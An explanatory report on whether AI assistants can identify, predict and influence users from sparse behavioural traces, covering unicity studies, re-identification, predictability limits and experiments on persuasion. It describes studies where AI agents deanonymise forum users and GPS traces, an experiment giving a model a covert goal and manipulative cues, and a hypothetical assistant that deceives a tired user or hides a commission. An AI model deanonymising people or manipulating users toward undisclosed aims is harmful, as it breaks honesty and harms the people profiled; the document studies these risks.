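# How far AI assistants can infer and exploit a user's behavioural patterns from sparse traces

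## What a behavioural trace is, and the steps from trace to influence

A behavioural trace is a record of something a person did, such as a phone's contact with a mast, a forum post, a card payment or a search query. Such a record can identify the person even when it carries no name. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a pseudonym in place of each name, and journalists later identified one user from her searches. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. Researchers have since inferred home addresses, likely religion and future movements from similar records.

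AI assistants, meaning language-model systems that serve one user over time, now bring together many kinds of trace about a person in the same system that talks to that person and acts for them. A system that can identify or predict someone cannot necessarily manipulate them. The evidence that traces identify people is much stronger than the evidence that they help anyone manipulate people, and the two kinds of result are easy to confuse.

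Hanna, an invented user, teaches at a school in Graz. Her assistant can see her calendar, where an entry reading only "K., 3rd floor" recurs every Thursday at four. It has a handful of locations from her phone, each of which is a spatio-temporal point, meaning one place at one time, such as the phone mast by the tram depot between 9 and 10 on Tuesday. It also has her requests for a restaurant that can avoid shellfish, for trains to Vienna, and for advice on whether a certain tablet can be taken with grapefruit. When the assistant looks up the trains, it works as an agent, a system that acts through outside tools. It makes a tool call, which consists of a request to another service, the request's arguments (the date and the stations) and the result. The assistant's user model of Hanna is whatever it keeps or derives from all this to guide later answers, and personalisation means fitting its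 output to that model.

### Five achievements

Someone with access to some of this material might manage any of the following:

- Single Hanna out, by finding that only one record in a large dataset fits a few known points. The unicity of a dataset is the share of people whom a given number of random points from their own trace singles out in this way.
- Name her, by linking that record to a known person. This is re-identification.
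- Predict her next action, for instance that she will be on the third floor again next Thursday.
- Infer a trait she never stated, such as a chronic illness. This is attribute inference.
- Change what she does, so that she takes a train or buys a product that she would otherwise have left alone.

Detailed records make it easy to single a person out, but this does not reveal the person's name. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015), a reply to a well-known study of card payments, points out that even if a record is unique in the whole population, an attacker still has to link it to an outside source that contains identities. That link can be hard to find. d'Entremont and colleagues built profiles of 98,501 real, named people from public sources such as event programmes and professional biographies, then looked for those people in Google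 search records that had been anonymised under European Commission rules. Google's staff checked the suspected matches and found that the team had correctly re-identified 0.094% of its targets, or roughly 93 people. This rate is low, but the dataset had already lost much of its detail, so the result is weak evidence about raw traces. Each successful re-identification took about three hours of work and cost about €105.

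Identifying someone may also not require their name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes identifying a person to mean distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of an advertising firm that recognises visitors across websites by their device configurations. The firm has no names or email addresses, yet it profiles each visitor and picks adverts for them. Anyone who wants to influence Hanna needs to recognise her when she comes back, but doesn't need her surname.

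Traits can also be inferred from records without names. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) describes an analysis of taxi data that picked out drivers who might be Muslim by comparing their idle periods with the five daily prayer times, without needing their identities. Such an inference can be loose, since a driver may stop at noon for lunch. A habit is often easier to predict than to interpret, because it can be perfectly regular while its meaning stays unclear. Hanna's Thursdays, for example, fit a clinic, a music lesson and a union meeting equally well. One system in the same survey sorted places into 14 categories with 73% accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from home and work, where people spend most of their time.

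The widest gap is between predicting behaviour and changing it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment in which over 53,000 New York college students were randomly assigned to receive either ordinary college emails or additional reminders to renew their financial aid. Targeting a limited number of reminders at the students predicted to be least likely to file for renewal worked very poorly, because those students were also hard to influence. The best policy started with students whose predicted chance of filing was middling and put the least likely last.

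The reason is that a forecast and an effect are different quantities. Let Y(1) be what a student does with the reminder (1 for filing, 0 for not filing) and Y(0) what the same student does without it. A forecast estimates Y(0). What a would-be influencer needs is the average difference among people with characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Estimating τ(x) well requires an experiment or strong assumptions, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same student. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) uses "Lost Causes" for people who will refuse with or without a nudge, and "Sure Things" for those who will comply either way. Nudging does not change what either group does, even though both are highly predictable. Grewal (2019) summarises a parallel from marketing in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. In simulations on data from a wireless provider and a membership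 organisation, Eva Ascarza found that offers aimed at the customers most likely to leave retained fewer customers than offers aimed at those most likely to respond.

Prediction can still help someone trying to influence behaviour. Athey and colleagues got their best results by feeding predicted behaviour into a simple model of the reminder's effect, and they estimate that reminding the right half of the students would have captured about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. But they needed data from an experiment to fit that model. Influence also doesn't require a profile. In 2017 the reminders raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37%, even though their wording was much the same for everyone.

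### Three observers

What anyone can do with Hanna's traces depends on their access to them. Her assistant and the company that runs it can see the calendar entry, the locations and the question about tablets in full. The railway's server receives only a date and two stations. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such a service a local observer. Their global observer is a gateway or platform that all the agent's calls pass through and that can link a user's sessions over time. An outsider with a released dataset may have records on a million people, including Hanna, probably without names and perhaps with the times rounded, and can compare them at leisure with anything else that is public.

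Under European law, the same information can now be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). This depends on the means each organisation is reasonably likely to use to identify people.

A defence therefore also has to suit the observer. One example is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organisation releases. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the central version, in which a trusted curator keeps everyone's raw data on a server and adds noise to the statistics before releasing them. This protects Hanna from readers of the statistics, but not from the curator or a thief who breaks into the server. In the local version, each person's device adds noise before sending the data, so the curator never holds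 the true values. The results are less accurate because the noise from all the devices adds up. NIST notes that Apple's local system for measuring which emojis people use gives useful results only for the most popular ones.

A statistician can work with a blurred appointment time, but an assistant that relied on one would send Hanna to the clinic at the wrong hour. Removing her name from tool calls hides it from the railway, but the assistant's provider still sees everything it saw before. A contract that forbids re-identification may restrain a research partner who signs it, but the EDPB would still have the data's owner consider intruders, whom the contract doesn't bind.

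### Precision, recall and the guess without data

Studies of re-identification usually report precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets that the attacker identifies correctly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to identify the people behind 338 profiles from the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%. An attacker who may decline to answer can raise precision, but lower recall, by guessing only when confident.

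Both numbers depend on the set-up. The task is harder when the pool of candidates is larger or may not include the target. Suppose an attacker correctly names 67 of every 100 people who have a match and wrongly names 7 of every 100 who have none. If everyone has a match, the results look excellent. If only 100 of 1,000 people do, the attacker produces 67 right names and 63 wrong ones, and precision drops to about half. Lermen and colleagues assume in most of their experiments that a match exists, and they separately test cases where it may not.

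A low average can conceal a serious risk to a few people. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) cites the classic attack on Netflix ratings, which reached very high confidence for only 2 of 50 targets. The attack might look harmless when averaged over all 50, but it was far from harmless for those two. The risk depends on whether the attacker can tell which guesses are reliable. The EDPB does not count it as a successful inference when someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce, gets one right and has no way of knowing whose.

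Inferred traits also need to be checked against a guess made without the person's data. Francis and Wagner imagine an attack that predicts the sex of people in an employment dataset with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing from anyone's record. Real research has skipped this check. In 2019 John Abowd of the US Census Bureau reported that an attack on published census tables could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population. Two other researchers then showed that assigning attributes at random from national statistics did about as well. A later claim about inferring race and ethnicity failed when compared with an even simpler guess, that everyone belongs to the majority group of their census block. The bureau's revised analysis excluded those majority residents and still found a real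 but narrow risk, with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

Attacks on machine-learning models have the same problem. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that always guessing the most common value beat three published attacks in three of four settings. In their study of tool calls, Duan and colleagues also tested their attacking models without the calls. The models recovered 26.25% of synthetic users' attributes with the calls and 17.97% without them, so the traces added about eight percentage points.

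This baseline measures only what a trace added, not whether the person comes to harm. If Hanna's assistant correctly guesses from her age and job alone that she worries about money, her traces have revealed nothing, but the guess can still shape how the assistant talks to her.

### Testing for influence

An assistant might sway Hanna because it has data about her, or because it is persuasive to everybody. Telling these apart takes a randomised comparison between a personalised system and the same system without her data. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind with charity appeals. Each participant saw six posts, some written by people and some by a language model, in generic, personalised and falsely personalised versions, with the charities rotated among the versions. The falsely personalised posts addressed the wrong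 sort of person, for example a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman when the reader was an older, conservative, religious man. They help show whether the match to the reader matters or only the tailored tone. The researchers recorded how much of a ten-cent bonus people gave away separately from how persuasive they rated each post, because people can find an appeal persuasive without donating. Personalised posts did better in one experiment, and falsely personalised posts did worse in the other. The personalisation used only age group, gender, politics and religiosity, which is far less than an assistant's user model would hold.

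The effect a study can measure depends on its control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared people who talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with people who read static cards, across 10,101 participants in three countries. The difference between those groups is the effect of a conversation with the model, which does not isolate the effect of the model having information about the user.

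### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind is not in itself an abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments that lead people to endorse a new belief as their own, while manipulation pursues a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass deliberate scrutiny.

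Personalisation can serve persuasion or manipulation. If the assistant uses Hanna's data to tell her that the later train is cheaper and her evening is free, it gives her a reason to take that train. If it waits until she is worn out after her Thursday appointment and then falsely warns her that seats are running out, it exploits a weak moment to deceive her. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) regards the second kind of tailoring as especially troubling, and also gives weight to whether the assistant has an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. This makes some cases hard to classify. If the assistant earned a hidden commission on the later train but mentioned only true and relevant facts in the train's favour, each sentence would pass as persuasion, but the commission would still count against the recommendation as a whole.

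Current measures of manipulation are incomplete. Akbulut and colleagues measure harm in the process by counting cues such as appeals to guilt or fear, and they use changed beliefs and choices as a proxy for harm in the outcome. In their public-policy experiments they gave the model a covert goal. When they also told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one; when they left that instruction out and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two, so more manipulative language did not reliably increase influence, at least on these topics. Counting cues also misses the covert goal, which was present in every conversation. A changed mind may owe as much to the model's sound arguments as to its tricks, so the researchers call their outcome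 measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than a measure of manipulation.

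## Phone records of 1.5 million people: how few points single someone out

Much of the evidence that traces can single people out goes back to *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues analysed fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location by the hour, but only as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed, which in a comparable dataset meant about one square kilometre. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

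A few points can single someone out, even though a mast in a busy district can serve thousands of phones in an hour, because combining a few vague facts quickly reduces the number of people who match them all.

### How to compute unicity

To compute unicity, researchers simulate an observer who knows a few points from someone's trace. *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), a study of card payments by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, describes the procedure step by step. For each person in the dataset, the researchers draw p points at random from that person's trace, then search the whole dataset for traces that contain all p points. The points single the person out if no other trace matches, that is, if |S(I_p)| = 1, where I_p is the set of known points and S(I_p) is the set of traces that match them. The unicity ε_p is the share of people singled out in this way.

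Suppose an observer knows that Hanna's phone was near the tram depot between 9 and 10 on Tuesday and near the main station between 5 and 6 on Friday. Forty phones in the dataset might fit both facts, but a third sighting may leave only one. The observer can then see everything else in Hanna's trace, including her Thursday appointments.

Rossi, Walker and Musolesi (2015) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* that the 2013 study took its test points from the same traces it then searched, so the observer's knowledge always matched the records exactly. Identification is harder for someone working from a photo or a social-media post, who might have the hour wrong or know about a moment when the phone left no record.

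In another respect, picking points at random makes it harder to single someone out. Random points mostly fall where a person spends most of their time, and many neighbours or colleagues share those places. An observer who could choose the points would pick an occasional trip to a distant village instead.

### Why so few points are enough

Some arithmetic shows how the candidates disappear. Assume that 1 user in 200 shares any given point with Hanna, and that the points are independent, so that sharing one does not change a user's chance of sharing another. Each new point then keeps only 1 candidate in 200. Among N people, the expected number of others who still fit after p points is about

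N × (1/200)^p

If each point rules out all but one in 200 of the remaining people, one point in a dataset of 1.5 million people leaves 7,500 others who match, and two points leave about 37. Three points leave an average of about 0.2, so roughly 83% of people would have no match left. Four leave about 0.001, so practically everyone would be unique.

Real points are not independent, because where a person is at one time helps predict where they will be at another. Once an observer knows that a phone was near Hanna's school on Tuesday morning, learning that it was there again on Wednesday morning rules out hardly anyone, since most people who work nearby came back too. If 1 in 5 of the remaining candidates shared each further point, the 7,500 people left after the first point would shrink to 1,500 after the second, 300 after the third and 60 after the fourth.

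*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used three months of call records for 1 million people, again by mast and hour. Two points singled out 69% of them, three 93% and four 98%. If the points had been independent and equally common, the 69% would imply that about 1 person in 1,640 shared each point, and a third point should then have singled out 99.98% of people instead of 93%. Most people can be singled out with fewer points than the example with 1 in 200 suggests, but a minority whose movements overlap heavily with other people's need more.

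Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested which features of the data affect unicity. Their models overestimated it when they simply counted possible combinations, or when they scattered each person's masts at random across the country, although real people mostly use masts close to one another. The models also overestimated it when they ignored the daily rhythm of phone use or people's preference for a few favourite places. The ten most visited locations account for more than 85% of activity in an average trace. But shuffling which of a person's own places went with which of their own times made little difference. A person can therefore be unique without keeping an unusual schedule, as long as their trace combines enough places and hours.

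### Coarser records

An obvious remedy is to blur the data by reporting districts instead of masts, or half-days instead of hours. de Montjoye and colleagues made their records coarser in both space and time and fitted a formula that gives unicity from the resolution and the amount of outside information. They found that unicity falls approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. If v is the number of times coarser the data become, then, for a fixed amount of outside information,

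ε ∝ v^(−1/10)

Making the records ten times coarser multiplies unicity by 10^(−1/10), or about 0.79, so a unicity of 95% would drop to about 75%. To halve unicity, the records would have to be 2^10, or 1,024, times coarser. If the rule held that far and the publisher blurred only the times, each one-hour slot would have to grow to about six weeks, which is too coarse for most uses of location data.

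An observer can also make up for coarser records by learning more points. *Unique in the shopping mall* tested card records with 15-day time windows, shops grouped into clusters of 350 and only approximate prices. Four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of customers in these records, but ten singled out more than 80%. Coarsening therefore protects Hanna much less from someone who has a month of her calendar than from someone who has seen her twice in town.

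With GPS data, which are far more precise than mast records, a single point can be enough. Rossi and colleagues examined traces of 536 San Francisco taxis, 20 people at an American college and 70 residents of Beijing. One location with its time singled out nearly every taxi and every person at the college, and 89.5% of the Beijing group. When the researchers removed the times, the share of taxis singled out fell below 40%, because taxis use the same streets. The other two groups stayed about as unique as before, because their traces contained homes and offices that nobody else in the data used. All three groups are small, though, and a person who is unique among 70 people may match many others in a city.

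### Does it hold for a whole country?

Even in a sample of a million people, someone whose record is unique may have a match in the rest of the population. Khaled El Emam, a privacy researcher, raised this objection to the card study, in which four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million customers. In *On Re-identification* (2015), an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he estimated that these customers were a 5% sample of some 22 million adults and argued that risk must be measured across that whole population.

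He illustrated this with a simulated population in which each person either had a unique trace or shared one with exactly one other person. In that simulation, 90% of the sample would look unique even if fewer than 1% of the population were. He thought the true figure was much more likely to be below 1% than near 90%.

A person with one double looks unique in a 5% sample unless the double is in it too, and the chance of that is about 5%. So if everyone in the population had exactly one double, nobody would be unique, but about 95% of the sample would appear to be.

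El Emam was right that a sample can exaggerate unicity, but his number assumes that lookalikes come only in pairs. A sample is more likely to include a lookalike when the group is larger. For someone with twenty lookalikes, a 5% sample has nearly a two in three chance of including at least one. Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that, for any given sample result, El Emam's method gives the lowest possible unicity for the whole population. They then tested it on phone data from a million people. In a sample of 200,000, two points singled out 86%. El Emam's method predicted 30% for the full million, but the measured figure was about 70%.

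In direct measurements, unicity with three points fell slowly, from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. Estimates for larger populations had to come from a simulation, which gave each imaginary person ten neighbouring masts and a number of records, then drew times and places to match the patterns in the real data. The simulation reproduced the measured decline well and put unicity with four points at 93% in a dataset of 60 million people.

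That estimate is uncertain. For 20 million people, the same simulation gave about 99%, slightly more than the 98% measured among 1 million, although adding people can only lower unicity. The researchers also ran 63 versions of it with different assumptions about how often people use their phones and how they divide their time among places. At 20 million people, four points singled out 88% of them on average across these versions and 43% in the lowest, which is still far above 1%.

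The researchers also had an argument that does not need the simulation. Take one person and one set of known points, and let q be the chance that a random newcomer to the dataset fits them. In a dataset of N people, the chance that nobody else fits is

(1 − q)^(N − 1)

A person's chance of staying unique falls as the number of people, N, grows, but each newcomer lowers it by less than the one before, because a person can lose their uniqueness only once. A curve of this shape is called convex. Unicity is an average of such curves, so it is also convex and never drops below its tangent line at any point.

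The researchers estimated a lower bound on unicity (the share of people singled out) in larger populations by extending the slope they measured between 900,000 and 1 million people. With four points, the bound starts at 98% and falls by about 1.3 percentage points for every extra million people, reaching 73% at 20 million and 22% at 60 million. With five points, the curve is almost flat at 1 million, and the lower bound at 60 million is 87%.

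El Emam's pairs also produce a straight line, because each person added is equally likely to be someone's missing match. The line starts at 100%, passes through a single measured value and keeps falling at the same rate. The 2021 bound is higher because it uses the slope at a million people, where the real curve has already begun to flatten.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that all the traces come from the same distribution, so the result applies to a dataset that grows by adding people from the same population, but not to one that starts with commuters and then adds prison inmates. The second is that the traces are independent, which is not quite true of couples or of colleagues who travel together. Farzanehfar and colleagues treat such ties as negligible in a large dataset. This seems reasonable for most people, since even couples usually spend their working hours apart,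 but they did not measure the effect.

The claim that a larger dataset restores anonymity looks wrong for phone locations recorded by mast and hour. The question is less settled for card payments, which El Emam was writing about. Each card record in the 2015 study gave only the date and the shop, one of 10,000, and unicity may fall faster in such data as more people are added.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) found in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that how fast identification gets harder as the population grows varies a good deal with the kind of data. They track a slightly different quantity, correctness, which is the share of people an attacker would match correctly by guessing among everyone who fits. If four people fit, the guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. By their formula, a technique that is 99% correct among 100 people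 and 80% correct among 1,000 would be only about 21% correct among 10,000.

The formula has two adjustable numbers, one for how much information the attacker has on average and one for how common rare combinations are. When fitted to tests on 10% of a dataset, it predicted results for the full dataset with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points for purchases, apps and call records. Rocher and colleagues report that identification from location traces has stayed accurate in large populations, unlike identification from app use or writing style. De Montjoye co-authored the 2013, 2021 and 2025 studies, so a direct count by another team on a country-sized dataset would be useful.

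### Card payments and apps

The basic pattern also appears outside phone locations, but not with equal strength:

| Records | People | What one point consists of | Share singled out by four random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone locations, 2013 study | 1.5 million | a mast and an hour | 95% |
| Phone locations, 2021 study | 1 million | a mast and an hour | 98% |
| Card payments, 2015 study | 1.1 million | a shop and a day | 90% |
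| App use, 2021 study | 3.5 million | an app, with no time | 21.8% |

In the three months of card data, also knowing the rough price of each purchase raised the share of people who could be singled out by 22% on average. Customers with high incomes were easier to single out than those with low incomes (93% against 88% with four purchases), and women were easier to single out than men. How people divided their purchases among shops best distinguished these groups.

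The app figures come from *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021), which used a year of data from 33 countries. Four random apps single out comparatively few people because a few apps have millions of users, and knowing that someone uses one of those rules out almost nobody. When the researchers used each person's four least popular apps instead, they singled out 91.2% of people. They call both scenarios unrealistic and treat the random apps as a baseline and the least popular apps as an upper limit.

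The result also varies with the season and the country, because people's habits do. People were easier to single out in summer, when they turned to travel, sports and fitness apps. In equal-sized national samples, five random apps singled out 66.5% of Americans but only 41.2% of Finns. Rare facts do the most to single someone out, and this probably applies to an assistant's records as well. Hanna's question about an unusual tablet would rule out many more people than her request for tomorrow's weather.

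### From a unique trace to a name

Some papers use "reidentified" for people whose traces are merely unique. *Unique in the shopping mall* counts a customer as reidentified once only one trace matches the known points. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer objected to this in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018). They regard unicity as a new word for uniqueness, which still leaves the attacker to link the trace to a name.

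The critics also argued that proper anonymisation would have worked, using k-anonymity, a rule under which each record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. After the journal *Science* published an earlier version of the critique, de Montjoye and Pentland (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* that the critics had anonymised a synthetic dataset that did not resemble real behavioural records. The reply addresses whether k-anonymity would work, but not the point about linking.

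Attempts to link traces to outside data have succeeded much less often than unicity would suggest. Primault and colleagues describe a test with the traces of 2 million users and two smaller outside datasets about the same population. The best of seven existing algorithms re-identified only 20% of people. The outside data were real and had gaps and errors, so the attackers could not count on having four perfect points.

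More data makes people easier to match across datasets. MIT News reports on a model that links people's records across two city datasets, one containing over 70 million transport records. The researchers estimated that it would match 17% of typical users after one week of data and about 55% after four weeks. Even a correct match reveals a person's name only if one of the datasets includes names.

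An Australian case shows how public facts can put a name to an anonymous record, and how such a match can be wrong. In 2016 the federal health department published the medical bills of 10% of Australians, about 2.9 million people, without names. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, tried to find well-known people in the data using facts from Wikipedia and news stories, such as their children's birth dates or a footballer's operations.

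Teague first looked for herself in the data. It contained 17,310 women born in her year. Of these, 59 had children in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those 59 were in her home state. None matched the exact birth dates, so she was not in the sample.

The team searched for 43 other people, and seven of the searches returned exactly one record. The data was a 10% sample, which would include only about four of the 43 people on average, so some of the seven records may have belonged to strangers who happened to fit. Culnane and colleagues could rule this out with high confidence for some matches because a second public dataset, on how often each service was billed nationwide, showed that the patient was unique in the whole population.

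Location traces often contain a more direct lead to a name, because the place where a phone spends every night suggests a home address. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm inferred the home addresses of 172 drivers from GPS traces and looked up the addresses in an online phone directory, which gave him the right name for about 5% of the drivers. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave a similar task to AI agents that could search the public web. They used traces simulated from the real home and work addresses of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. The agents put a name to 19 traces and were right about 18. On average, each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes.

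The sample is small, and real GPS data can be noisier than the simulations. The results also depended heavily on what was already public. Thees and colleagues searched the web by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be named from public sources. The agents found 72% of those 25. People in a public residential register were easier to name than people with little presence online.

For 16 volunteers, the traces led to a home and, in most cases, a workplace, but no public information tied those addresses to one person or even one household. The agents correctly gave no name in 14 of these cases, named the wrong person in one, and picked the wrong household in the other. A phone company would already have its customers' names from their contracts.

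## How predictable daily movements are: 45,000 phone users

Four location points can single Hanna out among a million people, but they don't predict well where she will be next Thursday. That prediction depends on how regular her movements are. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this regularity in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, and concluded that a perfect algorithm could predict a typical phone user's location in the next hour at most 93% of the time. They calculated this upper limit from how repetitive people's records were, without building such an algorithm.

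The researchers began with three months of phone records for 50,000 people, chosen from about 10 million users. Each call revealed the nearest mast, which covered about three square kilometres on average. They included only heavy phone users, who used more than two masts and made or received a call at least every two hours on average. Even so, a typical person's location was unknown for about 70% of the hours. The researchers corrected for the gaps by extrapolation, tested the correction on 100 people with complete hourly records, and dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps, leaving 45,000.

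### Entropy in three versions

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so a choice among 64 equally likely places has six. If some places are likelier than others, the entropy is lower:

−Σ p_j log₂ p_j

Here p_j is the probability of finding the person at place j, and the sum runs over all the places.

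Song and colleagues calculated three entropies for each person. The random entropy, log₂ N, treats all N places as equally likely. The uncorrelated entropy uses the formula above, so it reflects how often the person visits each place. The real entropy also reflects the order of the visits and the time spent at each place.

Suppose Hanna's records contain four places, so her random entropy is 2 bits. If she spends half her hours at home, a quarter at school and an eighth at each of the other two, her uncorrelated entropy is 1.75 bits. Her real entropy is lower still if she tends to visit the places in the same order, and zero if her timetable never varies.

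For a typical person in the study, the random entropy was about 6 bits and the real entropy 0.8 bits. The person's location was therefore as uncertain as a random choice among 2^0.8, or 1.74, places instead of 64. Most of this regularity was in the order and timing of visits. With visit frequencies alone, the highest possible prediction accuracy was only about 30% for a typical person, and it varied widely between people.

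### Estimating the real entropy

Calculating the real entropy directly would require the probability of every possible sequence of places, which nobody has. Song and colleagues instead borrowed a method from data compression, the Lempel–Ziv estimator, which exploits the fact that repetitive sequences compress well. For each entry i in a record, it finds the shortest run of places starting there that has not occurred earlier in the record. The length of that run is Λ_i. In a regular life, long runs repeat, so these lengths are large. For a record with L entries, the estimate in bits, as Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2022) give it in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, is

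S ≈ L log₂ L / (Λ_1 + Λ_2 + … + Λ_L)

In the record "home, school, home, school, home, school", the first two entries are new, so each has length 1. At the third entry, "home, school" has occurred before but "home, school, home" has not, so the length is 3. If the record ends before a new run appears, the usual convention is to use the number of remaining entries plus one. The six lengths are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 13, so the estimate is 6 × 2.585 / 13, or 1.19 bits.

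That is much too high, since a strict alternation has a true entropy of zero. The same pattern gives 0.26 bits with 100 entries and 0.04 with 1,000. The estimator is accurate only with a long record, even for a very simple routine.

### From entropy to a limit

The step from entropy to accuracy uses a result called Fano's inequality, which Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) derive in their review *Predictability of Complex Systems*. At any moment, the best guess is the most likely place given the person's history. Call its probability p. The other N − 1 places share the remaining probability, 1 − p, and the uncertainty is greatest if they share it equally. The entropy at that moment is therefore at most

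H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second is the most uncertainty there can be about where the person is if the guess is wrong.

Let Π be the average of p over all moments, which is the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Because the expression is concave in p (its curve bends downwards), the inequality still holds for the averages, so S is at most H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1). This quantity falls as Π rises above 1/N. The highest accuracy compatible with a given entropy is therefore the Π that makes the two sides equal:

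S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For someone with 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, the limit Π is about 93%. At Π = 0.93, H(Π) is about 0.366 and the second term, 0.07 × log₂ 49, is about 0.393. They add up to 0.759, which closely matches the entropy. The study's typical values, 64 places and 0.8 bits, give almost the same limit.

The researchers were most surprised by how little the limit on predictability varied from person to person. Nobody's limit was below 80%, and people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten. As a simple comparison, the researchers found where each person was most often during each of the week's 168 hours. People were in that place about 70% of the time, with the figure rising to about 90% at night and dipping at lunchtime and in the early evening. The researchers chose these places using the same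 records they tested them on, so a forecast made in advance would probably be a little less accurate.

### People mostly stay where they are

People's locations in the next hour can be predicted with high accuracy without any data on where they usually go. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed phone locations from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, mostly students. With hourly slots and areas about as large as those in the 2010 study, they estimated an upper limit of 95.5% on prediction accuracy. A rule that always guessed "same place as now" was right 88.3% of the time.

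They then removed the repeats, so that a record such as A, B, B, A, A became A, B, A, and asked where the person would go next. The limit on prediction accuracy dropped to 71.1%. They also tested an actual predictor, a first-order Markov chain, which named the place that had most often followed the current one. It was right 39.8% of the time.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) got similar results in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, with 454 people from the same Copenhagen project and a different way of grouping coordinates into places. Their upper limit on accuracy in predicting the next place was 68%. The Markov predictor scored about 40%, and always guessing the person's most visited place scored about 30%. Adding the hour and day improved the predictions, but accuracy stayed below 45%. Each person's detailed records covered between three months and a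 year, so a lack of history was not the main reason for the low accuracy.

Visits to new places were a larger problem. Between 20% and 25% of moves were to a place not already in the person's record, and people visited about 70% of their places only once. Even after months of tracking, they added about four new places a week. A predictor that chooses from past places will miss every first visit. Students change classrooms and may explore more than other people, so someone with a fixed workplace could be easier to predict. The two studies also drew on the same pool of students, so they are not independent evidence.

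Accuracy also depends on the size of the area being predicted. Xu and colleagues describe a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in which Markov predictors were more than 90% accurate, close to the theoretical limit. But as Cuttone and colleagues note, the task was to predict the prefecture, an area like a county, where someone would end the day. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) reports that deep-learning models are over 80–90% accurate in many urban datasets. Those models predict where someone will be in the next time slot, so people staying put may again explain much of the accuracy. Someone who wants to catch Hanna on her way somewhere would need to predict when she moves and where she goes, which is harder.

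### Errors in the limit itself

Short records make the entropy estimate too high and therefore the predictability limit too low. In *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, Han, Sun and Zheng (2018) applied compression methods to car trips that averaged only 35 road segments. They obtained a limit of about 82% for predicting the next segment, but a neural network had already reached 87.8% on the same data, so the estimate could not be a true upper limit. The problem should be smaller in the 2010 study, where the traces were much longer, at about 2,350 hourly entries, but it would be serious for a few days of Hanna's movements.

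A second error makes the limit too high. Song and colleagues set N to the number of places a person had visited, but nobody can get from one place to all the others within an hour. Xu and colleagues describe a correction that replaces N with the largest number of places that ever directly followed any single place. In the example above, cutting N from 50 to 10 at the same entropy lowers the limit from 93% to about 90%. When there are fewer possible next places, the same uncertainty means the best guess must be wrong more often. According to Cuttone and colleagues, this correction lowered the limit to 81–85% in one study.

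### Language models with a few days of history

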